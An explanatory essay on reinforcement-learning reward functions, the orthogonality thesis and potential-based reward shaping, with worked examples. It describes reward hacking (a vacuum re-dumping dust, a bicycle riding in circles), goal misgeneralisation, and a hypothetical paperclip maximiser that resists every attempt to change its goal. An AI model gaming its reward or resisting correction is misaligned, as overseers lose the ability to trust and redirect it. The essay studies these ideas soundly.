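# Whether an AI system can have a reward function that no human would recognise as sensible

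## What a reward function is and what makes one look senseless

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, a separate rule called the reward function gives the result a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that actions followed by higher scores become more likely. Engineers have used the method on game-playing programs, walking robots and the language models behind chatbots. Although the reward function is the only measure of success that this kind of training uses, it often doesn't describe what the system is for. A reward function can look absurd on paper and produce good behaviour, or look reasonable and produce nonsense. A system can also come out of training with a goal that appears nowhere in its reward function.

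### A vacuum cleaner that earns points for dust

A robot vacuum might earn one point for every gram of dust it sucks up. This rule is its reward function, which yields a number rₜ at each time step t. The vacuum is an agent, meaning a system that observes a situation, acts, and observes the result. It observes through a camera and a dirt sensor, and it can move, suck or empty its bin. The rule by which it chooses among these actions is its policy. A crude policy would be to suck wherever there is dust and otherwise move on. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that are set by training.

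Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, fixes how much less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the vacuum collects 10 grams in the first step, nothing in the second and 5 grams in the third. The return is 10 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 14.05. The return would be 10 if γ were 0, because only the first step would count, and 15 if γ were 1, because all three steps would count equally.

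Now suppose the room holds 10 grams of dust in all, and the vacuum can tip out its own bin. If it cleans the floor and then waits, it gets a return of 10, the most it can get without putting dust back on the floor. If it instead tips the dust out after cleaning and sucks it up again, it gets 10 + 0 + 8.1 = 18.1. If it keeps doing this for ever, the return approaches 52.6.

Russell and Norvig (1995) gave an early version of the example in a footnote in their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, warning of an agent that brings in a load of dirt each morning in order to clean it up. They explained that somebody might still choose such a measure because weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is. The chapter *Intelligent Agents*, from a later edition, has the version with the tipped-out dust and proposes a better measure, one point for each clean square at each time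 step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. In a room with a single square, this change reverses the ranking of the two behaviours.

| Behaviour over three steps (γ = 0.9) | One point per gram | One point per step that ends with a clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean once, then wait | 10 + 0 + 0 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 |
| Clean, tip out, clean again | 10 + 0 + 8.1 = 18.1 | 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81 |

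### Goal, reward, best behaviour and learned objective

Everyday talk about what an AI system "wants" mixes up four things. The first is the intended goal, which is what the designers hoped the system would achieve. The second is the reward function, as a person wrote it or a computer learned it. The third is the behaviour that would earn the most reward. The fourth is the learned objective, the goal that best explains what the trained system does. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre in Washington, uses three levels: the task the designer has in mind, the proxy the designer specifies, and what the system does. The vacuum example shows why the third level needs to be split in two.

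When a reward doesn't match the intended goal, it is usually because the reward describes a means to that goal. The point-per-gram rule, for example, rewards collecting dust, which is a means to a clean floor. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) argues that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. The designer may not be able to see the mistake at the time. If they tested the rule only on vacuums with sealed bins, grams collected and cleanliness rose together, and the rule was a good one for those machines. For this reason, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a written reward is only evidence about what the designer wants, and that an agent should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

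The best behaviour depends on the surroundings and the discount factor, γ, as well as on the reward function. Suppose the designer adds a 5-point penalty for opening the bin. For a vacuum with a full bin and a clean floor, tipping out the dust and collecting it again is now worth −5 + 10γ. At a γ of 0.9 that is 4 points, so the trick is still worth doing. At 0.4 it is −1, and the vacuum does better to sit still. Someone who read the two lines of the reward without knowing γ could not tell which would happen. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines the reward-maximising policy relative to what the agent has learned about its environment, and treats it as the policy of a very capable agent. Real systems may fall well short of it.

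So the trained vacuum may not do what earns the most reward. It may never have opened the bin during training, and so never found the trick, in which case it cleans floors well under a bad reward. Or the homes it trained in may all have had their dust on dark rugs. It might then learn to seek out dark rugs, and in a new home it would keep cleaning a spotless one while dust lay on the pale tiles next door. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formally defines this failure as one in which the agent earns little reward in new surroundings, but its actions are more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is a device following a fixed routine. This excludes a vacuum that just spins in a corner. The paper calls the reward used in training the "intended objective", which merges the designer's wish with the designer's formula, although the two differ under a point-per-gram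 rule.

These gaps have standard names. Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way that fails the intended goal, as with the tipped-out dust. Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing, in new situations, a goal that matched the reward only in training, as with the dark rugs. DeepMind (2022) stresses that goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct. The blog post *Reward Function Design* describes one way this happens. Many systems learn a value function, which predicts future reward, and judge their plans by that prediction without checking the reward. Training brings the prediction closer to the reward, but the two diverge in circumstances unlike those in training. The post gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted, although taking it would be rewarding.

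How closely a trained system's objective follows its reward is disputed. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward acts on a network more like a chisel than an instruction. It expects that rewarding a robot for picking up trash will strengthen whatever routines in its network recognise trash and go after it, without creating a desire for the reward signal itself. The writer Gwern has argued the opposite for a broad range of algorithms, according to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*. Part of the disagreement may come from considering different kinds of system. A program that calculates the expected return of each possible plan and picks the highest is built to target reward, whereas a network adjusted by training contains no such calculation unless it has learned one.

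### Senses of "counterintuitive"

People can find a reward counterintuitive for quite different reasons.

A reward function can work even if its formula looks wrong. Suppose the designer stops rewarding the robot vacuum for collecting dust and instead gives it a point each time it crosses a patch of floor it has not crossed in the past day. The formula doesn't mention cleanliness, but if the brush is always running, a high-scoring vacuum will have brushed the whole floor. It also gains nothing by tipping out its bin to collect the same dust again. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues allow for such rewards by separating two functions. A fitness function measures what the designer cares about, and a search then finds the reward function that most raises the agent's expected fitness, which need not resemble the fitness function.

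A reward function's formula may look right but reward nonsense, as the point per gram does. Giving the vacuum a point for every minute its own sensor shows a clean floor also sounds fair, but if something covered the sensor, the vacuum could earn points while the floor was dirty. *Intelligent Agents* therefore recommends scoring the state of the surroundings, since an agent that judges itself could get a perfect score by deluding itself.

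A reward function may also have no formula that a person can read. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes several possible rewards for an agent that maintains a company's software: a hand-written count of the tests the code passes, a function derived from human judgements or from a written constitution of good behaviour, or some combination. Where answers are either right or wrong, the reward can come from a verifier, which is a program or model that marks them. A verifier that is a language model is called a judge. A reward model is a neural network that has learned from human preferences to score answers. For the vacuum, homeowners might pick the cleaner floor from pairs of photographs, and a network would learn to predict their choices. The trained network is a very long list of numbers. If dirt is hard to see in dim light, the network may have learned to score dim rooms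 highly, and reading the numbers would not reveal this.

A learned reward can still be inspected. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out that objectives are often simpler than the means of reaching them ("get to the airport" is shorter than a description of the drive), so studying the reward directly may expose an error that would be hard to spot in the behaviour of a system trained on it. It is less clear whether this holds for a large reward model, because its objective comes in the same opaque form as a policy.

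Finally, the reward may be sensible while the trained system pursues something else. The vacuum that seeks dark rugs would behave the same way if its reward had been one point per clean square.

Surprising behaviour does not by itself show that any of this has happened. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, surprised human experts with a pivotal move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, but it was playing to win, as intended. DeepMind (2020) places such moves on a spectrum with undesirable exploits at the other end, and concedes that there is no objective way to tell them apart. Anyone judging the behaviour has to compare it with the intended goal.

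### Why the mathematics admits any reward

Formally, a reward function is any rule that assigns a real number to each observation and action. A robot vacuum could get a point whenever it faces north. The return would be well defined, some policy would maximise it, and a training algorithm would search for that policy just as it would for one that collects dust. Singh and colleagues write that rewards in reinforcement learning (RL) are "abstract signals whose source and meaning are irrelevant to RL theory and ...".

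Even the sign of the rewards can be meaningless. Suppose the vacuum gets 1 point for each step with a clean floor and 0 for each step with a dirty one. Subtracting 8 from both changes the rewards to −7 and −8. In a task that never ends, this lowers every policy's return by the same amount, 8/(1 − γ), or 80 points when γ is 0.9, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But if the vacuum can end the task by switching itself off and get 0 from then on, the best policy is to switch off at once, because every step it stays on brings a negative reward.

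The theory does contain conditions on goals, though they are of another kind. They come from work on the reward hypothesis, the claim by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising a sum of rewards. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count this claim among the dogmas of the field. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when it holds. They start from preferences over possible histories, a history being a sequence of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest observation and action, together with a discount that may vary from step to step, can reproduce those preferences exactly when five axioms hold:

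- Completeness: any two prospects compare, even if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: for any prospect ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by the discount for that step.

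All five concern consistency, and none restricts what the preferences are about. If a set of preferences satisfies them, so does the same set with every ranking reversed and each reward multiplied by −1. A preference for filthy floors can therefore satisfy them just as well as a preference for clean ones. They do rule out some attitudes that people hold. Somebody who thinks that justice and mercy cannot be weighed against each other violates completeness, and no reward function captures that attitude.

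It follows that a reward no person would recognise as sensible is possible, and trivially so, since anyone can write one down in a line. How often such rewards and goals arise when designers are trying to avoid them is a separate matter, and so is how competently a system pursues them. The paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, combines a pointless goal with extreme competence, but the mathematics of reward does not show that anyone will build one. Those matters need cases, and the same four questions apply to each:

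1. What did the designers intend?
2. What does the reward pay for?
3. What did the system do?
4. Would a person reading the reward have seen it coming?

For the point-per-gram vacuum, the answers are a clean floor, collected dust, and, if the vacuum finds the trick, an endless cycle of tipping out dust and sucking it back up. The fourth answer depends on the reader, since someone who knew that the bin could open might well have foreseen the problem, while someone who had seen only the formula probably would not have. When the reward is a network, the only way to read it is to try it on examples and look at the scores.

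## The paperclip maximiser and the orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) contains the best-known thought experiment against the common expectation that a highly intelligent machine would notice its goal was pointless and stop pursuing it. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has this goal because a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing its goals. The machine turns first the earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists every attempt to give it a different goal.

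The paperclip maximiser has no malice towards people, and it need not be wrong about any fact. It could know that its makers hate what it is doing. Paperclips are only an example. According to *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, they are a suitable one because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips stir little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

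### Intelligence as skill at reaching goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalised the example into the orthogonality thesis: in principle, an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The maximiser may also mine iron ore, but only to make paperclips, so mining is an instrumental goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point's position along one axis does not limit its position along the other.

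The thesis relies on a narrow definition of intelligence, as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. In its simplest form, a planning program picks the plan π with the highest value of

E[U | π]

Here U scores each possible outcome, and E is the average score, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the program follows π. Suppose a factory's planning program predicts that plan A will yield 900 paperclips and 10 jobs, while plan B will yield 400 paperclips and 60 jobs. The program picks A if U counts paperclips and B if U counts jobs. The predictions are the same in both cases, and better predictions would help with either goal.

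A final goal in this sense is closer to a learned objective than to a reward function, because the thesis is about what a finished agent pursues, whatever training or programming produced it.

Bostrom suggests that people find strange goals implausible because they judge all minds by a small human sample. The political thinker Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring, because it would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, and might have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. This is a good reason to distrust the intuition that strange goals are implausible, but it doesn't prove that every combination of intelligence and goal is possible.

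### From ideal agents to machines that people could build

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, gave a more detailed argument for a narrower claim. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. By his loose test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points.

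Armstrong begins with agents that have unlimited resources. AIXI, a mathematical ideal devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but in theory no agent is better at maximising whatever reward signal it receives. Armstrong pairs each measurable goal with a signal that gives reward when the world meets that goal, so AIXI could pursue any of them.

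This step has a gap, because AIXI maximises the signal, which can be high even when the goal has not been met, as with the robot vacuum's covered sensor. Armstrong acknowledges that measuring a goal raises subtle problems but sets them aside. His other ideal agent avoids some of them. It is a being outside the universe, with unlimited computing power and a decent grasp of physics, that advises an obedient helper inside. It could predict how many actual paperclips each action would lead to.

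Armstrong then asks whether such agents could physically exist. Suppose a being with AIXI's resources and some goal G tried to design a real machine that would pursue G. Anyone who thinks that no capable agent with goal G can exist must believe that this designer would fail, that a human society would fail after a million years of well-funded effort, and that no course of reinforcement learning or evolution could produce such an agent. As Armstrong admits, most of these consequences only illustrate how strong the denial is and don't show that it is false. The hardest one to accept is that a rich human society strongly motivated to achieve G could not achieve it. Human societies already make paperclips, and given a strong enough reason they could make far more. Their members would be working for money or out of fear, but the society as a whole would pass Armstrong's test for having the goal.

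Armstrong also considers what people could build, assuming that they can build human-level AI at all. If the program has a separate scoring rule, like the factory planner's U, the designers can swap it for another. A neural network may have no such part, so he describes other routes. Human motives range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and a digital copy of a person's brain would share that person's motives. Designers could go further by using instrumental goals. A person with a gun to their head will apply their full intelligence to almost any task. A designer could build a similar threat into a single system, in which a simple module checks progress towards G and threatens to erase a capable module that values only its own survival. The system as a whole would then pursue G. Armstrong says that these arguments make the thesis more likely to hold for machines people could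 build, but do not prove it.

Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable for superintelligent machines, because the process that creates them might be able to produce only some goals. On one opposing view, which he calls convergence, all human-designed superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. He replies that a designer with goal G would try hard to keep the machine from drifting away from G, so convergence would have to happen even when designers expected it and tried to prevent it. He grants that this reply works less well against the weaker view that some large categories of goals are out of reach.

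His strongest argument involves an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to and pick the one that best serves G, so the pair would act as a superintelligent agent with that goal. A critic who accepts that oracles are possible has to explain why this combination would fail. The critic's better option is to deny that a system could become a good oracle without having particular goals of its own.

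### Exceptions and a stronger version

Nobody defends the thesis with "any goal" taken literally, and Armstrong says it would then be false. An agent that wanted to be much less intelligent might start out very intelligent but would not stay so. An agent that needed twenty years to check its goal each time could hardly function. Bostrom adds that a very unintelligent system may be unable to have complex motives.

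*Orthogonality Thesis*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives other exceptions. Some goals dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for an ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. Others are impossible to achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once. An agent could have that goal, but no amount of intelligence would help it succeed.

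AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI that a computer could in principle run, can only have goals defined in terms of its own inputs, such as maximising a reward signal, so there is no easy way to give it the goal of creating real diamonds. Yudkowsky does not count this limit on one design against the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that at least one possible design exists for each goal.

Yudkowsky separates a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form says that because making paperclips is a solvable problem, there is a possible agent that solves it because it wants paperclips. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself. To support the strong form, he imagines aliens who offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how many paperclips a plan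 would produce, or looking for a better plan. They would also remember to eat, and would do scientific research if it led to more paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions, and he sees no reason it should be worse at answering them.

*Orthogonality*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument with tiny titanium cubes. Someone who has to sell cubes to feed their family keeps making them even after realising that they are boring. In another mind, the mental machinery that works out how to make cubes could control action directly, rather than as a means of earning money.

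The strong form could be false even if the weak form is true. A paperclip maximiser might keep its goal only if a blind spot hid the goal's pointlessness from it, and that blind spot might make it a worse planner than a person working for pay. Yudkowsky also reports that Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, assigns significant probability to the idea that only certain goals would stay stable when a powerful real-world system reflected on itself. The stable goals might be about the system's own inputs, and the goals people would like it to have could then be unstable.

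Even the strong form concerns only how well an agent can think once it has a goal, so it does not imply that strange goals are as easy to instil as sensible ones. *Orthogonality* points out that any given method of creating AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others.

### Strange desires in people

Philosophers have long used human examples to ask whether a desire can be mistaken. David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. He argued that reason deals with truth and falsehood, while a preference is neither true nor false. Reason can correct a poor choice of means or a false belief behind the preference, such as the belief that the scratch will be fatal. It cannot correct someone who simply minds the scratch more.

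If Hume is right, the paperclip maximiser makes no error of reason either. Bostrom thinks Hume's view supports the orthogonality thesis but argues that the thesis does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent without any desire, a highly intelligent agent might have desires strong enough to override that motivation, or might not form those beliefs at all.

Elizabeth Anscombe came closer to calling such desires impossible. In *Intention* (1957), she imagines a person who wants a saucer of mud but says they don't want it for anything. She thinks a listener cannot make sense of this without learning what the person sees in the mud. It might symbolise something or be pleasant to have. *On Desiring the Desirable* quotes her requirement that a person "should see what he wants under the aspect of some good". The person may be wrong that the thing has this good quality, but the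 quality must be one of the many real forms of good.

Velleman criticises this view in *The Guise of the Good*, calling the agent in such theories "a square", who does nothing intentionally unless he regards it or its consequences as desirable. If Anscombe is right, it may be wrong to say that the maximiser *wants* paperclips in the sense in which people want things. But it would still build the factories, and it would still have a goal by Armstrong's test.

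John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), describes a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, though he is otherwise intelligent and makes a living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls uses the example to test his theory that a person's good depends on the plan of life that would be rational for that person. He would first look for another explanation, such as a neurosis. But if it really is the man's nature to enjoy this and nothing else, and nobody can change it, Rawls accepts that counting grass is the man's good, which makes the desire very odd but not mistaken. Of all these characters, the grass counter is the most like the paperclip maximiser, because he uses real ability to support a pointless final goal.

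In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a man to show that some desires are irrational. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about any that will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, and he has no false beliefs that would explain the choice. Bostrom says the man could be excellent at prediction and planning, and so very intelligent in the sense that the thesis requires, but takes no position on whether he is irrational.

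That reply depends on what the man is like when Tuesday arrives. The philosopher Sharon Street worked through the details in 2009 with a character called Hortense, and *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) retells the story. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to find a way to stop herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that she is a bad planner as well as a strange one, since her goals change twice a week and she keeps working against herself. The paperclip maximiser doesn't have this problem, because its goal stays the same.

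Street's other character, Indy, stays indifferent on the Tuesday itself, and feels pain then with something like the detachment of a Buddhist monk. Richard Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), objects that Indy may just be scheduling pain for days when it does not make him suffer, which is sensible. To isolate the strange desire, Chappell imagines a man whose pains feel the same every day and who cares about the date itself. Given the choice, this man would rather have a machine make him suffer intensely on Tuesday than moderately on Wednesday, even if the machine must first convince him that the Tuesday is a Wednesday. Chappell finds this as irrational as ever. This man also fits Bostrom's reply best, because his preferences stay the same and he can plan for them without working against himself.

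### Whether "intelligence" means two things

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis if intelligence means skill at reaching given goals. They object to how people combine it with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. In that claim, superintelligence means a greater degree of human-like intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. They doubt that this general kind of intelligence could be combined with every possible goal.

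Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and much improved version of the Go-playing program. To be dangerous, it must be able to think beyond the board and realise, for instance, that it could win by bribing its opponent or that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. Yet it must apparently never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this limit arbitrary. They see no reason why a machine that can work out what is relevant to its situation should not also consider whether its goal is a good one.

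Dung answers in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the machine could reach this question and still have no motive to change. The thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from skill at moral reasoning, so the machine might write excellent papers on ethics. The thoughts on either side of Müller and Cannon's line also differ in whether they bear on winning at Go. Being turned off affects the chance of winning, so that fact is useful in a search for winning moves, while the idea that other things matter more than Go has no effect on that chance.

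Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Dung replies by comparing a machine's final goal to the human drives for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. The comparison is shaky, since hunger strikers act against the drive to eat, although he could say that they override the drive without losing it. He also replies that people and machines may differ, because training may set a machine's final goal independently of its reasoning. In any case, the human evidence shows only that some intelligent agents change their final goals. To refute the orthogonality thesis, a critic would have to show that every sufficiently intelligent agent must do so.

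### Whether moral knowledge would change the machine

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist may argue that a superior reasoner would discover these truths and see that maximising paperclips is wrong. Dung discusses a version by the mathematician Olle Häggström, which adds the premises that the moral truths are knowable and that moral internalism is true. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. If all this is true, a superintelligence would know what is right and be motivated to do it.

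The premises have considerable support among specialists in the nature of morality. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, 65% of these specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% favoured internalism, compared with 45% who favoured the opposite view.

Dung replies by pointing to how internalists treat amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but are completely unmoved by it. Internalists don't usually deny that such people exist, but they say that an amoralist who calls something wrong is not making a sincere moral judgement, and may be using the word only as other people use it. They can say the same of a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism therefore affects how philosophers should describe such a machine, but doesn't make it impossible.

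The realist might answer that the machine then lacks an important kind of understanding, and so is not superior to people in every way. Bostrom can accept this, since he allows that an agent might lack some faculty it would need to fully comprehend moral facts and still reason faultlessly about means. The dispute is then about whether the missing understanding would make the machine worse at anything else. Yudkowsky thinks it need not, since a maximiser could predict very accurately what people will say and think about morality. He accepts that one form of internalism, the view that what is right must motivate every mind that understands it, contradicts the orthogonality thesis. But anyone who holds that view must either find a practical weakness in the maximiser or say that its accurate predictions about morality do not count as understanding.

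Dung reports that the philosopher Peter Railton, citing evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, proposes that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other. If so, removing a system's sensitivity to moral considerations might seriously damage its general problem-solving. The realist needs this kind of evidence, but Railton does not claim that every possible way of building a superintelligence would make it moral.

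### Whether reflection would revise the goal

Bostrom's 2003 paper already argues that the maximiser would keep its goal. An agent judges its options, including changing its goals, by the goals it has at the time. If the maximiser came to care about people instead, it would make fewer paperclips, so the change would be bad by its present standard. Yudkowsky compares this to Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill.

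The argument assumes an agent with a clearly identified top goal, and Bostrom says it need not apply to people, who may not have one. His 2012 paper also lists cases where an agent with such a goal might still change its goals. It might adopt a new goal so that trading partners will trust it, or drop part of a goal because storing it takes more resources than it is worth. In these cases, the agent makes the change because it serves the goals it already has.

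Petersen makes the best case that reflection would lead the machine to a better goal. He begins with the vagueness of the goal of making paperclips, which leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could ever use because all the paper and all the people have been turned into clips. Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn the details of its final goal.

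This leads to what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard was already its real goal. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen's solution is coherence, a good fit among all of an agent's beliefs and goals. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

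Petersen then argues that seeking coherence would lead the machine to consider goals other than its own. A planner has to coordinate with its future selves, and for software that can split and copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor. The line between an earlier self and a designer isn't sharp either, so the machine would treat its designers' purposes as relevant to its own and see that they wanted *useful* paperclips. The designers' goals are in turn connected to other people's. Petersen thinks an agent seeking coherence among everyone's goals would plausibly be doing ethics.

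The weak point is the inference that a system filling in the details would do so from its designers' purposes. A network trained to recognise paperclips would score a clip 20 nanometres long, just as a reward model trained on photographs of floors would score a floor in dim light. The score might be a poor guide to what anyone intended, but it would settle the question without any thought about the designers. Coherence alone is not enough either. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering.

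Petersen also accepts that his argument would not cover a simple goal that programmers could specify exactly, such as maximising the number of clips with a given alloy, shape and size. He is inclined to doubt that a superintelligence could have such a simple goal, but his reasons are tentative. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

Dung thinks none of these objections addresses the central issue. To undermine the thesis, a critic would have to show that an agent can have or learn certain abilities only if it has certain final goals. Reinforcement learning gives some evidence against this, since developers can train systems to excel at almost any reward that arrives often enough to learn from. Dung leaves open whether systems could also learn to solve a broad range of complex real-world tasks from such a wide variety of rewards. A network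 rewarded for finished paperclips might learn to bend wire but never learn to do research. A brilliant paperclip maximiser could still be possible in that case, but its makers would have to develop its abilities some other way.

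## A reward that punishes progress and still teaches the right route

Many tasks give an agent nothing to learn from until it succeeds, so designers often add rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which rewards a designer can add to any task without changing the best policy. Some of them look perverse, such as a penalty for moving towards the goal.

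The designer first chooses a potential function, Φ (the Greek letter phi), which gives a number to each state, meaning each situation the agent can be in. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem is that the best policies under the new reward are exactly the best policies under the old one, whatever numbers the designer chose for Φ.

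### A fine for advancing

Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, A and B, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. In A it can quit for a reward of 0.5 or step to B for a reward of 0. In B it can reach the goal for a reward of 1 or step back to A for a reward of 0. Quitting and reaching the goal both end the task. From A, going on to the goal is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is more than the 0.5 for quitting, so the agent should step to B.

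Now the designer sets Φ(B) to −10 and Φ to 0 everywhere else. Stepping into B adds 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9 to the reward. Leaving B in either direction adds 0.9 × 0 − (−10) = 10.

| Move | Original reward | Reward with Φ(B) = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | −9 |
| Quit at A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B to the goal | 1 | 11 |
| B back to A | 0 | 10 |
| Return from A for advancing to the goal | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | −9 + 0.9 × 11 = 0.9 |

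Under the new rewards, quitting at A is still worth 0.5 and advancing is still worth 0.9, because the 11 points at the goal make up for the penalty for entering B. Someone who read the rewards one line at a time would probably miss this and think the designer wanted to keep the agent out of B. At B, going on to the goal is also still the better choice. It is now worth 11, while stepping back to A and acting optimally from there is worth 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 10.81. Under the original reward the two figures were 1 and 0.81, so the gap is 0.19 in both cases.

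### Why the extra rewards cancel

The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path. For a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second also adds γ²Φ(s₂), which the third subtracts. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left. A path of T steps leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) in the same way.

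If the task ends, and the designer has given every end state a potential of 0, the first of these two terms is 0. If the task never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards 0, and so does the term, as long as Φ stays within fixed limits. In both cases the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount, here 0 from A and 10 from B, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a university lecture on the theorem, points out that near-best policies therefore stay near-best. This matters because training seldom finds the best policy.

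The condition on end states is easy to break. If the designer gave the "quit" state a potential of 1, the reward for quitting would be 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, and the agent would quit. As long as the condition holds, the potential can be as misleading as the designer likes without changing the best policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to let an AI model supply the potential.

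The extra rewards can even be positive for every step of a pointless loop. If Φ is −10 in both A and B, each step between the rooms earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, so an agent that paces back and forth forever gets a return of 10. But quitting at A now gives a return of 10.5 and going on to the goal gives 10.9, so pacing is still the worst of the three. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people sometimes misstate the theorem as meaning that loops earn nothing.

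Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other kind of addition can change the best policy in some environment, though it may be harmless in a particular one. Cutting the reward for quitting from 0.5 to 0.1 does not correspond to any potential, but it leaves the best policy in the two rooms unchanged because advancing was already better. If the reward for reaching the goal had been only 0.3, quitting would have been better (0.5 against 0.27), and the same cut would have made the agent advance.

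### The bicycle that rode in circles

Suppose the designer keeps the 10 points for retreating but drops the penalty of 9 for advancing. An agent that starts at B and paces between the rooms now earns 10 + 0 + 8.1 + 0 + … = 10/(1 − 0.81), or about 52.6. Reaching the goal earns 11, so the agent never finishes. The total is the same as for the robot vacuum that tips out its dust for ever, because both rewards give points for one half of a round trip and deduct none for the other half.

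Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), where a simulated bicycle had to learn to balance and then to ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, gaining reward on the part of each lap that took it closer to the goal and losing none on the rest. Circles of a certain size are also very stable for a bicycle, which made the circling easy to sustain.

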